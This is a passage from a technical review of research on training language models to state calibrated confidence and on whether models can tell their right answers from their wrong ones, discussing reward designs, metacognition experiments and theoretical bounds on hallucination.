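A model is overconfident on a question when its average confidence $C$ exceeds the frequency $J$ with which its responses are right. If its right responses also tend to have higher confidence than its wrong ones, training for accuracy raises $C$ by making right responses more common. The argument is that calibration requires $C$ to fall, so the two gradients point in opposing directions.

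The derivation leaves out a term. Calibration error depends on both $C$ and $J$, but the proof differentiates it only with respect to $C$, which amounts to holding the accuracy target fixed. Let the error be $(C-J)^2$, and let $\Delta$ be the average confidence of right responses minus that of wrong ones. With the missing term restored, the alignment of the two gradients (in the measure that Ma and colleagues use) is

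$$2(C-J)\,J(1-J)\,(1-\Delta).$$

A positive value means the gradients agree. For an overconfident model that is sometimes right, every factor is positive. The last factor could be zero only if the model gave every right response 100% confidence and every wrong one 0%, and then it would not be overconfident.

For example, suppose a model is right half the time and has 95% confidence in its right responses and 85% in its wrong ones. If right responses become one percentage point more common, accuracy rises by one point but average confidence rises by only a tenth of a point, so the gap between them narrows. The conflict that Ma and colleagues describe would arise if a developer kept the target fixed and let the calibration loss change which responses the model writes.

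Damani and colleagues' reward compares each confidence with the outcome of the same response, so the target is not fixed in advance. At confidence $c$, a correct answer earns $2c$ more than an error, with 1 coming from correctness and $2c-1$ from the Brier penalty. The penalty adds 0.9 to the incentive to be right at 95% confidence and subtracts 0.8 at 10%. The two parts therefore oppose each other when confidence is below 50%, rather than in overconfident models, and the total incentive to be right stays positive at any confidence above zero.

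This suggests that any loss of accuracy should fall mainly on hard questions. Ma and colleagues' results for Qwen3-8B partly fit this. The fairest baseline is a model trained only on correctness that also had to state its confidence when tested. Compared with that model, the combined reward raised accuracy on the three easier mathematics tests, for example from 88.0% to 90.2% on MATH-500. Accuracy fell on the two hardest, from 40.0% to 32.8% on AIME 2024 and from 28.3% to 24.1% on AIME 2025. The average over all five fell from 57.4% to 56.5%. (The correctness-only model averaged 60.4% when it didn't have to state its confidence, so the choice of baseline affects the average more than the choice of reward does.) Each AIME set has only 30 problems, which Ma and colleagues ran four times, so the larger drop amounts to about nine attempts out of 120. With the larger Qwen3-14B, however, the combined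 reward gave lower accuracy on all five tests, and weak incentives on hard questions don't explain the drops on the easier ones.

Other experiments found smaller losses. Damani and colleagues made four comparisons, covering three models, on the kind of task they had trained on, and the combined reward lowered accuracy by 0.2 to 0.9 points. *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* repeated the comparison with Qwen3-8B, using three training runs for each method, and found losses of 2.4 points on mathematics and 2.8 on programming. The loss therefore seems real on long reasoning problems, but usually small. Developers of newer methods still take it seriously. *RL-ARC* (2026), which also scores confidence in the reasoning process, aims to improve calibration "without substantially sacrificing accuracy".

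A detail of the algorithm may explain part of the disagreement. Both Damani and colleagues and Tan and colleagues left out the usual division by the standard deviation of a group's rewards. If all eight responses to a question are right and differ only in their stated confidence, their rewards differ only slightly. Dividing by the equally small standard deviation enlarges these differences to the same scale as in any other group, so the model learns to favour some correct solutions over others because of the confidence stated after them. None of these experiments tested whether this reduces accuracy.

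### Separate rewards for reasoning and confidence

Ma and colleagues' own method avoids that problem by splitting each response in two. It applies only a correctness reward to the reasoning and answer tokens, and only a confidence reward to the tokens that state the confidence. Both parts still use the same network weights, so training one can affect the other.

The confidence reward is the negative of the distance between the stated confidence and a target. The target is the average of the response's own outcome (1 if correct, 0 if not) and the share of correct responses in its group. Including the group makes the target less noisy, but it also means the target partly measures how often the model gets the question right, rather than only whether this answer is right.

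With this method, Qwen3-8B averaged 60.8% on the five mathematics tests, slightly above correctness-only training. Its ECE was 0.128, against 0.139 for the combined reward. Discrimination also improved, with an AUROC on AIME 2024 of 0.914, compared with 0.823 for the combined reward and 0.556 for the stated confidence of the correctness-only model. When Ma and colleagues stopped separating the rewards but kept the rest of the method, accuracy fell to 57.3% and ECE rose to 0.258. This is good evidence that the separation helps, but it doesn't show that opposing gradients are the reason, since less noise in the reasoning reward would have the same effect.

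The method also has a theoretical weakness. Ma and colleagues prove that separate training gives the right confidence under a strictly proper scoring rule, but the unsquared distance they use is not one. Suppose a model is right 70% of the time on a question and can't tell its right responses from its wrong ones. With a large group, the target is 0.85 after a correct response and 0.35 after an error. The average distance is 0.21 if the model states 70% but only 0.15 if it states 85%, so the reward favours overconfidence. On a question the model gets right 30% of the time, stating 15% gives the smallest average distance.

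*Beyond Verbalized Confidence* also retrained this method and found that separate rewards improved discrimination on mathematics but not calibration. AUROC rose from 0.775 to 0.848, but ECE was 0.217, no better than the 0.199 of correctness-only training. Accuracy was 72.2%, compared with 70.6% for correctness-only training.

### Confidence as a differentiable output

All these methods train the model to write its confidence as a number in text, so values it rarely writes get little training. Training can adjust confidence more directly if confidence is a probability inside the network.

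This is simplest when a question has a fixed list of options and the confidence is the probability $p_k$ of the option the model picks. Replace the correctness-only reward with $z-p_k$, treating $p_k$ in the reward as a fixed number. If option $k$ is right with frequency $d_k$, the average update is

$$\sum_k p_k(d_k-p_k)\nabla\ln p_k=-\tfrac12\nabla\sum_k(p_k-d_k)^2,$$

which lowers a Brier score. In the earlier example where A is right for 60 of 100 questions that look alike, the probability of A now settles at 60% instead of 100%.

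*Narrow Decision Models* (2026) points out that when the right option is known, one can minimize the scoring rule directly and avoid sampling noise. But less noise does not guarantee a better result. *SanSi* (2026) compared this kind of reinforcement learning with a direct supervised loss in a small decision model. Accuracy was about the same, and reinforcement learning had the lower ECE in all three pairs of runs.

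A reasoning model writes open-ended answers, so its answer still has to be sampled, but its confidence does not. The method in *Beyond Verbalized Confidence*, from September 2026, reserves two tokens, H and L, for this purpose. After the answer and a written analysis of its doubts, the model reaches a slot for its confidence, which is

$$c=\frac{\pi(H)}{\pi(H)+\pi(L)},$$

where $\pi$ is the probability the model gives to each token there. This is a form of internal confidence, but one that training has tied to correctness. Because $c$ varies smoothly with the network's weights, training can use the exact gradient of $(c-t)^2$, where $t$ is the same kind of half-and-half target that Ma and colleagues use. Reinforcement learning still trains the answer and the written analysis.

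Sampling the confidence number also adds error. If the sampled reports have mean $\bar q$ and variance $v$, and the true probability is $t$, the expected squared error is $(\bar q-t)^2+v$. When the true probability is 70%, a model that writes 60% half the time and 80% the other half has an expected squared error 0.01 higher than one that always writes 70%. Models can avoid this by always giving the same number in the same situation. In practice, they also gave the same few numbers in different situations, so right and wrong answers often had equal confidence. After separate-reward training, a user could choose among only 22 confidence thresholds on mathematics and 10 on programming, compared with 372 and 932 for the two-token method.

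The target has a drawback here too. *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* proves that the best value of $c$ lies between the chance that the response is right and the model's average accuracy on the question. With groups of eight and a question the model gets right half the time, the best $c$ is about 72% for a response with a 90% chance of being right and about 28% for one with a 10% chance. These values rank responses to the same question correctly, but they are too close together.

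Both calibration and discrimination improved nonetheless. In one run on mathematics, the method reached an accuracy of 75.3%, an ECE of 0.094 and an AUROC of 0.933. Part of the improvement came from an extra step that gives more weight to responses whose outcome differs most from the predicted confidence. Without that step, accuracy was 72.1%, almost the same as with separate rewards, but AUROC was still 0.904 and ECE 0.122. The method also gave better calibration than the combined reward when the model was trained on programming and tested on mathematics, with an ECE of 0.117 against 0.170.

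The same experiments included a check that needed no retraining. Instead of letting the older models write one number, the researchers averaged over all the digits they might have written, weighted by probability:

| | Accuracy | ECE as written | AUROC as written | AUROC averaged over digits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Mathematics** | | | | |
| Correctness only | 70.6% | 0.199 | 0.775 | 0.864 |
| Combined reward | 68.2% | 0.159 | 0.831 | 0.852 |
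| Separate rewards | 72.2% | 0.217 | 0.848 | 0.858 |
| **Programming** | | | | |
| Correctness only | 58.1% | 0.182 | 0.753 | 0.833 |
| Combined reward | 55.3% | 0.075 | 0.815 | 0.818 |
| Separate rewards | 57.6% | 0.153 | 0.776 | 0.849 |

The two models trained to state their confidence write numbers that separate right answers from wrong ones better than the correctness-only model's numbers do. When confidence is instead averaged over the digit probabilities, the three models are about equal. The correctness-only model's digit probabilities already contained much of the information, but sampling a single number hid it. Much of the apparent gain in discrimination from these two rewards therefore came from better expressing what the model could already distinguish.

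## What a model learns when trained to predict its own accuracy

A model's confidence can separate right answers from wrong ones even if it doesn't depend on the model's internal state, because mixing easy and hard questions can raise AUROC. A model that gets 90% of geography questions right but only 40% of chemistry questions could give those figures as its confidence, as could anyone who had seen its past results. Confidence training might teach a model which topics it does badly on, or it might teach the model to use something in its internal state that indicates whether a particular answer is right. The difference matters on new topics, where past results are no guide.

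### Accuracy near the training data, concentration elsewhere

Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026), in *LLMs Learn different forms of metacognition*, looked for evidence of both. They trained ten open-weight models to predict their accuracy on a question before answering it. The questions were about science, medicine and arithmetic and had four or ten options, and the models had to answer immediately, without reasoning. This let the researchers compute the exact probability that a model would choose the right option, which they used as its accuracy on that question. They tested the models on topics left out of the training data.

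Each model received extra trainable weights and a readout that turned its internal activity into a number from 0 to 1. Training minimized the squared difference between this number and the original model's accuracy. Before training, the models' stated confidence had a correlation of 0.04 with accuracy. After training, the readout had a correlation of 0.73. Some of the improvement may come from replacing stated confidence with a readout. The adapted network also could no longer answer questions, so it was a separate predictor of the original model's accuracy, built from the same weights.

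Yax and colleagues then compared the trained confidence with how concentrated the original model's answers were:

$$\text{concentration} = 1 - \frac{H}{\ln M}$$

Here $H$ is the entropy of the model's probabilities over the options and $M$ is the number of options. Concentration is 0 if the model gives every option the same probability and 1 if it puts everything on one option. For one of the models, Qwen3.5-9B, the trained confidence had these correlations on four-option questions:

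| Trained and tested on | Correlation with accuracy | Correlation with concentration |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 0.81 | 0.94 |
| Arithmetic | 0.99 | 0.84 |

The model was far too confident on many medical questions where it reliably chose a wrong option. Its confidence also never fell below 25%, the accuracy of a blind guess, although its accuracy was lower than that on many of the questions. In most of the other models, too, confidence tracked how consistently the model gave the same answer in science and medicine, but tracked accuracy in arithmetic.

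The difference seems to depend on how similar the test questions were to the training questions, rather than on the subject itself. The arithmetic test questions closely resembled the training questions, whereas the medical test questions came from separate fields such as ophthalmology. When Yax and colleagues gave the arithmetic-trained models questions on science and medicine, the models' confidence followed concentration there too. Across 38,581 test questions, confidence followed accuracy less and concentration more as the questions became less similar to the training data. The correlation was 0.49, so similarity explains only part of the variation.

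The researchers compare confidence that follows concentration to first-person knowledge, because the model uses a property of its own state that is available for any question. They compare confidence that follows accuracy to third-person knowledge, which an observer could gain by watching the model answer similar questions. Two further results fit this account. Models learned to follow concentration early in training and accuracy only later. When the readout was in the middle of the network instead of at the end, confidence still followed concentration but largely stopped following accuracy. But the arithmetic result has another possible explanation. The training targets came from an answer key, so the adapted network may have learned some arithmetic and used it to detect the original model's mistakes.

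### Errors that a model makes consistently

Concentration can't reveal an error that a model makes consistently, because it doesn't depend on which option is right. Suppose a model gives one of four options a probability of 97% and each of the others 1%. The model's accuracy on the question is 97% if the favoured option is right and 1% if it is wrong. Its concentration is 0.88 in both cases, so a confidence computed from concentration alone must also be the same in both.

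Training can calibrate such a confidence but can't make it distinguish right answers from consistent errors. If the favoured option is right on 80% of the questions with this concentration, the squared error is lowest at a confidence of 0.8 × 97% + 0.2 × 1%, or about 78%. The model is then calibrated on these questions, but like Flat it reports the same confidence whether it is right or consistently wrong. This also explains why the trained confidence stayed above 25%. A model with no preference among four options has an accuracy of 25%, and a reasonably competent model does better on average when it has a preference, so low concentration is never a reason to predict less than 25%.

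As models improve, consistent errors may make up a larger share of their remaining errors. In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) called an error self-consistent if 15 random samples all repeated the model's wrong answer. On a set of science questions, larger models made far fewer inconsistent errors than smaller ones, but about as many self-consistent errors or slightly more.

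They also tested ways of detecting inconsistent and self-consistent errors in four models on two datasets. Agreement among samples had an AUROC of 0.82 to 0.92 for inconsistent errors but only 0.36 to 0.54 for self-consistent ones. This drop follows almost directly from the definition, since the samples agree on every self-consistent error. Classifiers trained on the model's internal activity did better on self-consistent errors, with an AUROC of 0.75 to 0.86, or 0.69 to 0.79 when they were trained on one dataset and tested on the other. So a model's internal activity can contain information about self-consistent errors that agreement among samples doesn't provide.

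Adding the internal activity of a second model that read the same answers improved detection of self-consistent errors in every case. Different models seldom share these errors. Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent error.

### What carries over to new subjects and tasks

If confidence training teaches a model to recognize how consistent its answers are, the skill should carry over to subjects it didn't train on. Steyvers, Belem and Smyth (2025), in *Generalization of Fine-Tuned Uncertainty Communication and Metacognition in Large Language Models*, tested this with GPT-4.1-mini and Llama 3.1 70B. For each training question, they sampled several answers and measured how much they agreed. They then calculated how often answers with that level of agreement were correct, and fine-tuned the model to state that frequency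 as its confidence. This taught the model to give an estimate with a single answer that would otherwise require sampling several.

The answer key determined only the scale of the model's stated confidence. When Steyvers and colleagues skipped the lookup and trained GPT-4.1-mini to state the raw agreement among its samples, AUROC was about the same but ECE was 0.27 higher. The training therefore taught the model to rank its answers by agreement, but gave it no direct way to recognise wrong answers that its samples agree on.

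On new questions from the training subjects, GPT-4.1-mini's AUROC rose by 0.17 and its ECE fell by 0.57. The researchers also trained models on a second task, in which the model sees two questions and chooses the one it is more likely to answer correctly. The next table shows how well GPT-4.1-mini rated single answers in three subjects outside the training data. Each entry gives AUROC, then ECE.

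| Test questions | Before training | Trained to rate answers | Trained to compare questions | Trained on both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common misconceptions | 0.67 / 0.10 | 0.73 / 0.18 | 0.63 / 0.13 | 0.76 / 0.13 |
| Medicine | 0.71 / 0.23 | 0.75 / 0.18 | 0.69 / 0.27 | 0.79 / 0.15 |
| Law | 0.58 / 0.33 | 0.63 / 0.20 | 0.58 / 0.27 | 0.66 / 0.15 |

Training to rate answers improved discrimination in all three new subjects, though by less than in the training subjects. Calibration improved in medicine and law but got worse on common misconceptions. Training to compare questions did not improve ratings, and training to rate answers did not improve comparisons. Steyvers and colleagues conclude that the models learned two distinct routines instead of two uses of one signal. The models may instead have one shared signal but need separate practice to express it in each form. Training on both tasks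 improved ratings in both models. It also improved GPT-4.1-mini's comparisons in new subjects but made Llama's slightly worse.

In *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?*, Igoe, Grand and colleagues (2026) found nearly the opposite pattern of transfer. They gave models the results of up to 16 biology experiments and asked for the probability that a related hypothesis was true. The models were judging claims about biology rather than their own accuracy, but the same measures apply. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 ranked hypotheses fairly well, with AUROCs of 0.74 and 0.75, but their Brier scores were no better than the 0.25 a model would get by always answering 50%. A version of Qwen3-30B trained to minimize a proper scoring rule reached a Brier score of 0.18 and an AUROC of 0.82.

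When the researchers trained this model on two areas of biology and tested it on a third, its calibration carried over but its discrimination did not. The calibration result is less impressive because half the hypotheses in every area were true, so a model that had learned to centre its probabilities on 50% would have had the right average in any of them.

To rank its cases in the study by Steyvers and colleagues, a model needs to detect how settled its own answer is, which it can do in any subject. In the study by Igoe and colleagues, it needs to know which experiments bear on which hypotheses, and that knowledge is specific to each area. A probability scale carries over to a new subject only if a given signal corresponds to about the same chance of being right there. This agrees with Yax and colleagues' finding that confidence follows concentration everywhere but follows accuracy only near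 the training data.

### Better self-assessment without better answers

Steyvers and colleagues found that accuracy changed by only about one percentage point, which could have been chance. They expected this, because the models trained on their own most common answers instead of the correct ones. The gain in AUROC on the training subjects therefore can't be a side effect of higher accuracy. The opposite happened when Damani and colleagues trained a model on HotpotQA with the correctness-only reward. Its accuracy rose by 23 points, while its stated confidence became uninformative.

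Park and colleagues got a similar result by rewarding correct answers and accurate self-reports together. The model earns one point for a correct answer and another if it accurately reports, separately, whether it knows the answer. If it reports that it doesn't know, it earns one point in total whether its answer is right or wrong, so it gains nothing by failing on purpose.

Because the reward depends on two separate conversations, Park and colleagues used an evolution strategy instead of ordinary gradient training. They made many copies of the model with random noise added to the weights and scored each copy on the paired questions. They then moved the original weights in the direction of the noise from the copies that scored well, and repeated the process. They tested the result with type-2 $d'$, the measure of discrimination that corrects for a habit of answering yes, but did not use it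 as the reward.

| Model | Type-2 $d'$ | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 0.20 → 0.93 | 42.9% → 41.9% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 0.29 → 1.02 | 35.7% → 51.2% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.64 → 0.94 | 50.4% → 60.7% |
| Gemma3 4B | 0.04 → 0.92 | 46.5% → 55.6% |
| Llama3.2 3B | 0.20 → 0.89 | 53.7% → 55.6% |

Type-2 $d'$ can rise simply because accuracy rises. The smallest Qwen model gives the clearest evidence because its accuracy fell by a point while its self-reports went from nearly uninformative to moderately informative. Applying only the largest 10% of the weight changes was enough to raise the model's type-2 $d'$ to 0.75.

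To rule out the possibility that the model merely recognised topics familiar from pretraining, Park and colleagues taught the 1.5B model facts about fictional events, then trained its self-reports on ordinary trivia. Its type-2 $d'$ on the fictional facts rose from 0.20 to 0.65, with accuracy steady at about 51%. But its self-reports matched its results only 48.97% of the time, barely above the 48.91% it would have got by answering no every time. With a positive $d'$, these figures are possible only if the model answered yes to at most about 3% of the questions. The 0.65 therefore rests on few yes answers and is weak evidence that the skill carried over.

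Better calibration at constant accuracy doesn't guarantee better discrimination. *Self-Calibrating Language Models via Test-Time Discriminative Distillation* (Hedna, Strich and colleagues, 2026) trained four small models as they answered test questions, without using an answer key. The original model judged how likely its answer was to be true compared with several alternatives. When the stated confidence differed clearly from this judgement, a small update moved it closer. Every model's accuracy changed by no more than one percentage point.

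| Model | ECE | AUROC of stated confidence | AUROC of the judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.170 → 0.050 | 0.510 → 0.587 | 0.694 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.225 → 0.083 | 0.684 → 0.643 | 0.718 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.256 → 0.056 | 0.558 → 0.548 | 0.650 |
| Phi 3.5 Mini | 0.251 → 0.110 | 0.600 → 0.521 | 0.675 |

ECE fell by between 56% and 78%, but AUROC fell in three of the four models. In every model, the judgement used as the training target ranked answers better than the trained confidence did, so the models learned the target's scale better than its ranking. When Hedna and colleagues instead used raw agreement among samples as the target for Llama 3.2 3B, ECE rose to 0.432, far worse than before training. Steyvers and colleagues had avoided this problem by first converting agreement into observed accuracy.

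### Tests that don't ask for a confidence score

A model may have learned from its training text how people talk about confidence, so some researchers test whether it can act on its confidence instead. *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs* (Ackerman, 2025) adapts experiments in which animals can skip trials when unsure. In the Delegate Game, a model either answers a question or passes it to a teammate whose past results it has seen. The goal is to maximize the team's score, so the model should delegate the questions it is likely to get wrong.

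Ackerman measured whether models tended to answer the questions they had got right in an earlier test. The analysis controlled for visible signs of difficulty, such as topic and length, because a model could use those without using information about its own state. Many models still showed a significant correlation between answering and earlier correctness, but the highest across 17 models and four sets of questions was only 0.3. The correlations were low partly because correctness is a noisy measure of the model's uncertainty. When Ackerman used the spread of the model's answer probabilities instead, the correlation reached nearly 0.5 for the best model.

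Models often relied at least as much on visible signs of difficulty, and sometimes drew the wrong conclusion from them. Several, for example, delegated questions with numerical answers more often, although they were better than average at those. Some models, especially OpenAI's, also tended to answer questions themselves even when their teammate had a perfect record. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was the only model whose delegation ever raised the team's score above what either member would have got alone, by 5.4 points on one set of questions and 8.6 on another.

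In Ackerman's Second Chance Game, a model is told that its earlier answer was wrong and must give a different one, without seeing the earlier answer. To succeed, it has to work out what it would have said. Many models changed their answers more often than when told only that the earlier response had been lost, but even the best achieved only about half of the possible increase.

Training can strengthen the link between a model's uncertainty and its decisions. *Fine-Tuning Enhances Latent Metacognitive Capability in Language Models* (2026) trained Llama 3.1 8B on a delegation game in which the only labels were "answer" and "delegate". The model's stated confidence then followed its uncertainty more closely, even though it had not been trained to state confidence. Steyvers and colleagues, in contrast, found a skill that did not transfer, so whether a skill carries over may depend on the pair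 of tasks.

The study also found that, after training, the internal activity behind the model's confidence reports contained more information about how uncertain its direct answers were. Altering that activity along the relevant directions changed the reports while largely preserving accuracy, which is evidence that the model used the information. However, the study compared confidence with the spread of the model's own answer probabilities, not with correctness. The training may therefore have strengthened the same signal that Yax and colleagues found, which does not reveal errors the model makes consistently.

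*Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* likewise concludes that internal confidence controls whether a model abstains, at least when it answers multiple-choice questions without reasoning. In reasoning models, the wording of the reasoning also has a strong effect. *Nudgeability* (2026) inserted a sentence of confidence or doubt into a model's reasoning, then let the model answer or delegate to a tool. Across 18 experiments, the median difference in how often models delegated was 20.6 percentage points. But the models were only slightly better than random at choosing which problems to change their decision on. A model that learns to write more doubts may therefore delegate more without getting better at choosing what to delegate.

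### The model's own ability or general difficulty

Even a model that delegates well may only be recognising questions that most models find hard. Comparing several models can distinguish this skill from knowledge of its own ability. In *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition*, Moran and Whiting (2026) asked 20 models whether they could answer each question in six benchmarks. When one model said yes and another said no, the researchers checked whether the first did better on that question.

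The link was very weak, with a correlation of 0.037 on general-knowledge questions and 0.025 on olympiad mathematics, and it disappeared among models of similar accuracy. The reasoning models had often solved the problems in one mathematics set before judging whether they could, which may explain why that set seemed to be an exception. On factual questions, the models largely agreed about which questions were hard and differed mainly in how readily they said they could answer.

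In six of seven comparisons, the average judgement of all the models also predicted a model's success better than that model's own repeated judgements did. For Claude 3 Haiku on general knowledge, the AUROC was 0.75 for the group and 0.62 for the model itself. Averaging cancels out individual models' quirks, so the group could do better even if each model has some special knowledge of itself. The comparison between pairs is more direct, but Moran and Whiting took only one yes-or-no judgement per question, which could hide small differences in confidence.

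*Generalized Correctness Models* (Xiao, Patil and colleagues, 2025) trained models to predict correctness and reached a similar conclusion. Llama 3 70B was right 77.6% of the time when predicting whether it would answer a question correctly, and Qwen2.5 72B was right 78.2% of the time on the equivalent task. This is weak evidence, because Llama answered about 78% of such questions correctly and so could have done as well by always predicting success. Stronger evidence came from an 8-billion-parameter model trained on the past answers of eight models. It predicted each model's correctness better than a predictor trained on that model alone, by an average of 0.041 AUROC. Much of what predicts one model's errors therefore applies to other models.

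Models seem to have some private information about their factual knowledge. In *Masked by Consensus*, Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) trained classifiers to predict whether a model would answer a question correctly. Some classifiers used the model's own internal activity as it read the question, and others used a different model's activity. Over all questions, the classifiers that used the model's own activity did little or no better. But the models were right or wrong together on 75% to 80% of questions, so activity that predicted whether one model would be right could often predict the other's result too.

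Ashuach and colleagues therefore also tested the classifiers only on questions where one model was right and the other wrong. On factual questions, the model's own activity now gave better predictions than the other model's activity in all nine comparisons, by about 5%. On mathematics it gave no advantage. This test puts the other model's activity at somewhat of a disadvantage, because any sign that the other model succeeded now leads the classifier toward the wrong prediction. But the same disadvantage applied in mathematics, where no gap appeared, so it probably doesn't explain the whole difference on factual questions.

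The advantage on factual questions emerged in the early to middle layers and grew in later ones. Ashuach and colleagues take this as a sign that the model is retrieving facts from its own memory. Whether a model can recall a fact depends on what it learned, which another model can't determine from the question, whereas the difficulty of a mathematics problem is easier to predict from its text.

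## How well models can tell their right answers from their wrong ones

A model's private information about its answers can prevent errors only to the extent that it separates right answers from wrong ones. In May 2026, Yona and colleagues argued that models may never separate them well enough to eliminate errors on factual questions. They attribute past gains mainly to added knowledge and conjecture that recognising where a model's knowledge ends is inherently difficult. Their argument covers models answering without search or other tools when the questions are short and have clear answers, especially questions about obscure subjects.

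### The price of a low error rate

Yona and colleagues took their typical AUROC range of 0.70 to 0.85 from published research. One method, which samples several answers and measures how much they differ in meaning, averaged 0.79 over 30 combinations of models and tasks. GPT-4 reached at most 0.79 on medical questions, and GPT-4o-mini reached 0.68 to 0.72 when writing biographies.

In the simulation described earlier, a model with an AUROC of 0.71 has to withhold 52% of its right answers to cut its errors from 25% to 5%. The simulation recalibrates the model's confidence almost perfectly, so this loss comes from the overlap between its confidence in right answers and its confidence in wrong ones. The loss becomes negligible only at an AUROC of 0.95 or more, where the model withholds less than 5% of its right answers.

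The target of 5% errors is a share of all questions, including those the model declines. At an AUROC of 0.71, the model answers 36% of all questions correctly and 5% wrongly, so about one in eight of the answers it gives is wrong. For 95% of its given answers to be right, it would have to decline many more questions. The table shows the results for both targets for a model that gets 25% of questions wrong when it answers all of them, assuming that its confidence in right and wrong answers follows two normal curves, as in signal detection theory.

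| AUROC | Right answers withheld to cut errors to 5% of all questions | Right answers withheld to make 95% of given answers right |
|---|---|---|
| 0.71 | 52% | 94% |
| 0.80 | 36% | 67% |
| 0.85 | 27% | 46% |
| 0.90 | 17% | 27% |
| 0.95 | 7% | 11% |

The middle column roughly matches the simulation, although the exact costs depend on the shape of the curves.

Yona and colleagues have less evidence for their historical claim. The SimpleQA Verified results they plotted compare models at one point in time and don't show whether discrimination has improved from one generation to the next.

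### What newer models achieve

*The Metacognitive Profile Atlas* (2026) measured the AUROC of stated confidence for 33 models on up to 1,500 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic and professional subjects. Among Anthropic's Opus models, AUROC rose from 0.708 for Claude Opus 4.1 to 0.798 for Opus 4.5, then levelled off at 0.806 for Opus 4.6 and 0.792 for Opus 4.7. The models' ability to tell their right answers from their wrong ones may have improved along with their knowledge, though some of the rise could come from a change in which questions they missed.

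Other 2026 measurements mostly fall in the upper part of Yona and colleagues' range, and a few exceed it. *EarthRecord* (2026) asked models to draw conclusions about land from satellite images and state their confidence. *Benchmarking decision models against generative large language models on medical multiple-choice questions* (2026) used the probability a model assigned to the option it chose.

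| Model | Questions | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Satellite images | 0.79 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | Satellite images | 0.84 |
| GPT-6 Sol | Satellite images | 0.76 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | Satellite images | 0.67 |
| GPT-6 Luna Decisions | Medicine | 0.895 |
| JEV 1.13 | Medicine | 0.901 |

Each of the two medical results is based on more than 1,270 questions. JEV 1.13 gave 877 of its answers a probability of at least 90%, and only 15 of those were wrong. In *Confidence scores for gated automation of large language models* (2026), a trained confidence output scored 0.88, compared with 0.80 for three simpler predictors. None of these tests involves recalling obscure facts from memory, which Yona and colleagues consider the hardest case. Even with a score of 0.90, a model would have to withhold about a quarter of its right answers for 95% of the answers it gives to be right.

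A few reported values are higher still, but they are based on very few errors. *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (2026) found an AUROC of 0.956 for a DeepSeek model's stated confidence on 99 trivia questions, of which the model missed nine. One more error, given with higher confidence than any right answer, would have lowered the value to 0.86. In *Large Language Models Show Metacognitive Sensitivity in Medical Reasoning* (2026), GPT-5 had an AUROC of 0.919 on 108 medical questions, with only six errors. GPT-6 Luna made four errors in each language version of an exam in *Decision and System One models in rheumatology* (2026), too few for a useful estimate. As models improve, researchers need harder tests to get enough errors to measure discrimination.

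### Why a base model that cannot recognise errors must make them

Kalai and colleagues prove a link between avoiding errors and recognising them. Let $V$ be the set of valid statements and $E$ the set of plausible errors. In an imagined test, half the statements come from error-free training text, and the other half are errors picked at random from $E$. A base model takes the test by calling a statement valid if it gives the statement a probability above $1/|E|$. If $\mathrm{err}_{\mathrm{test}}$ is the share it misclassifies, the probability that it writes an error when it generates text satisfies

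$$\mathrm{err} \ge 2\,\mathrm{err}_{\mathrm{test}} - \frac{|V|}{|E|} - \delta.$$

Here $\delta = |\hat p(A)-p(A)|$ is the miscalibration that the pretraining loss pushes towards zero, and $A$ is the set of statements the model classifies as valid.

The proof needs only a few steps. Each half of the test contributes half its own error rate, so

$$2\,\mathrm{err}_{\mathrm{test}} = \bigl[1-p(A)\bigr] + \frac{|A\cap E|}{|E|}.$$

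The last term counts the errors that the model classifies as valid. The model gives each of them a probability above $1/|E|$, so the term is at most the model's total probability of writing one of them. The bracket is at most $\delta$ plus the model's probability of writing something outside $A$. Anything outside $A$ is either another error or a valid statement, and the valid statements outside $A$ have total probability at most $|V|/|E|$. Adding these parts gives the bound.

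A bound of the same form applies to answers to questions. For a birthday, there are 364 wrong dates and two valid responses, the right date and "I don't know", so $|V|/|E|$ is only about 0.5%. Suppose the training text always answers such questions with a date, but never mentions a particular person's birthday. A calibrated model then gives each of the 365 dates a probability of 1/365. This is below the threshold of 1/364, so the model classifies every date as invalid, including the right one. It misclassifies half the test, and the bound implies that it must be wrong almost every time it answers.

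The minimum error rate given earlier, the share of training facts that appear exactly once, estimates how common such unseen facts are. For $N$ training examples, using this estimate requires a further correction of $(35+6\ln N)/\sqrt N$, which is about 12 percentage points for a million examples but only 0.5 for a billion. Kalai and colleagues also show that some calibrated algorithm comes close to the bound, so the bound can't be much improved for facts of this kind.

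The bound explains why errors occur, but a model may still be able to detect them. A model that gives its most likely date a probability of 1/365 has a clear sign that it is guessing. Kalai and colleagues note that one could easily build a system that never errs, using a database of known answers and a calculator, if it said "I don't know" to everything else. Such a system avoids the bound because it is badly calibrated as a predictor of text.

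Errors with other causes can be much harder to recognise. If the training text repeats a misconception, a good text predictor will give it a high probability. The test in the theorem is also easier for a model than judging its own answers, because the test uses random errors, whereas the model's own errors are the wrong answers it gave the highest probability.

### Why the remaining errors may be hard to detect

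A model that can spot an error may also be able to avoid it. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) asked in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* why a model that can correct itself would not give the right answer the first time. If training removes the errors that a model could have caught, most of the remaining errors will be ones it can't catch.

Suppose a model gets 60 of 100 questions right, detects 30 of its 40 errors, and never doubts a right answer. Training then replaces 24 of the detectable errors with right answers. Accuracy rises to 84%, but the model now detects only 6 of its 16 remaining errors. If the answers it doubts count as low confidence and the others as high confidence, its AUROC falls from 0.88 to 0.69, even though it is no worse at checking its answers.

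However, this argument is incomplete, because a model can detect an error without being able to correct it. If someone's birthday wasn't in the training data, the model can identify its answer as a guess but has no better answer to give. The correctness-only reward also gives no credit for marking the answer as a guess. Training therefore leaves some easily detected errors in place.

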